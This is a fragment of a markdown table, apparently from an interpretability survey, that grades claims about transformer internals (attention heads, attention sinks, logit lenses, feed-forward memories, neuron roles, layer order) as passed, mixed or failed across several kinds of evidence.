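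|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised attention heads | Mixed: consistent timing, but unstable middle layers | Passed | Not applicable without attention heads | Passed | Mixed: other heads often compensate |
| Attention to tokens without content | Passed in a second BERT | Passed | Failed without the softmax constraint, as predicted | Passed: sinks form during training | Passed |
| Intermediate layers readable as words | Untested | Mixed: facts recovered from BERT | Untested | Untested | Passed for newer lenses |
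| Feed-forward layers as memories | Untested | Passed | Mixed: fact editing also works in Mamba | Mixed: stronger for values than for keys | Mixed: editing success does not reveal location |
| Single neurons with a recognisable role | Mixed: a small minority recur | Mixed: weaker match in copying models | Passed in recurrent networks | Mixed: descriptions barely beat random weights | Passed for some neurons |
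| An order of processing across layers | Passed for broad depth | Mixed: upper layers differ | Mixed: limited evidence from recurrent networks | Passed for growing abstraction | Mixed: many layers can change places |
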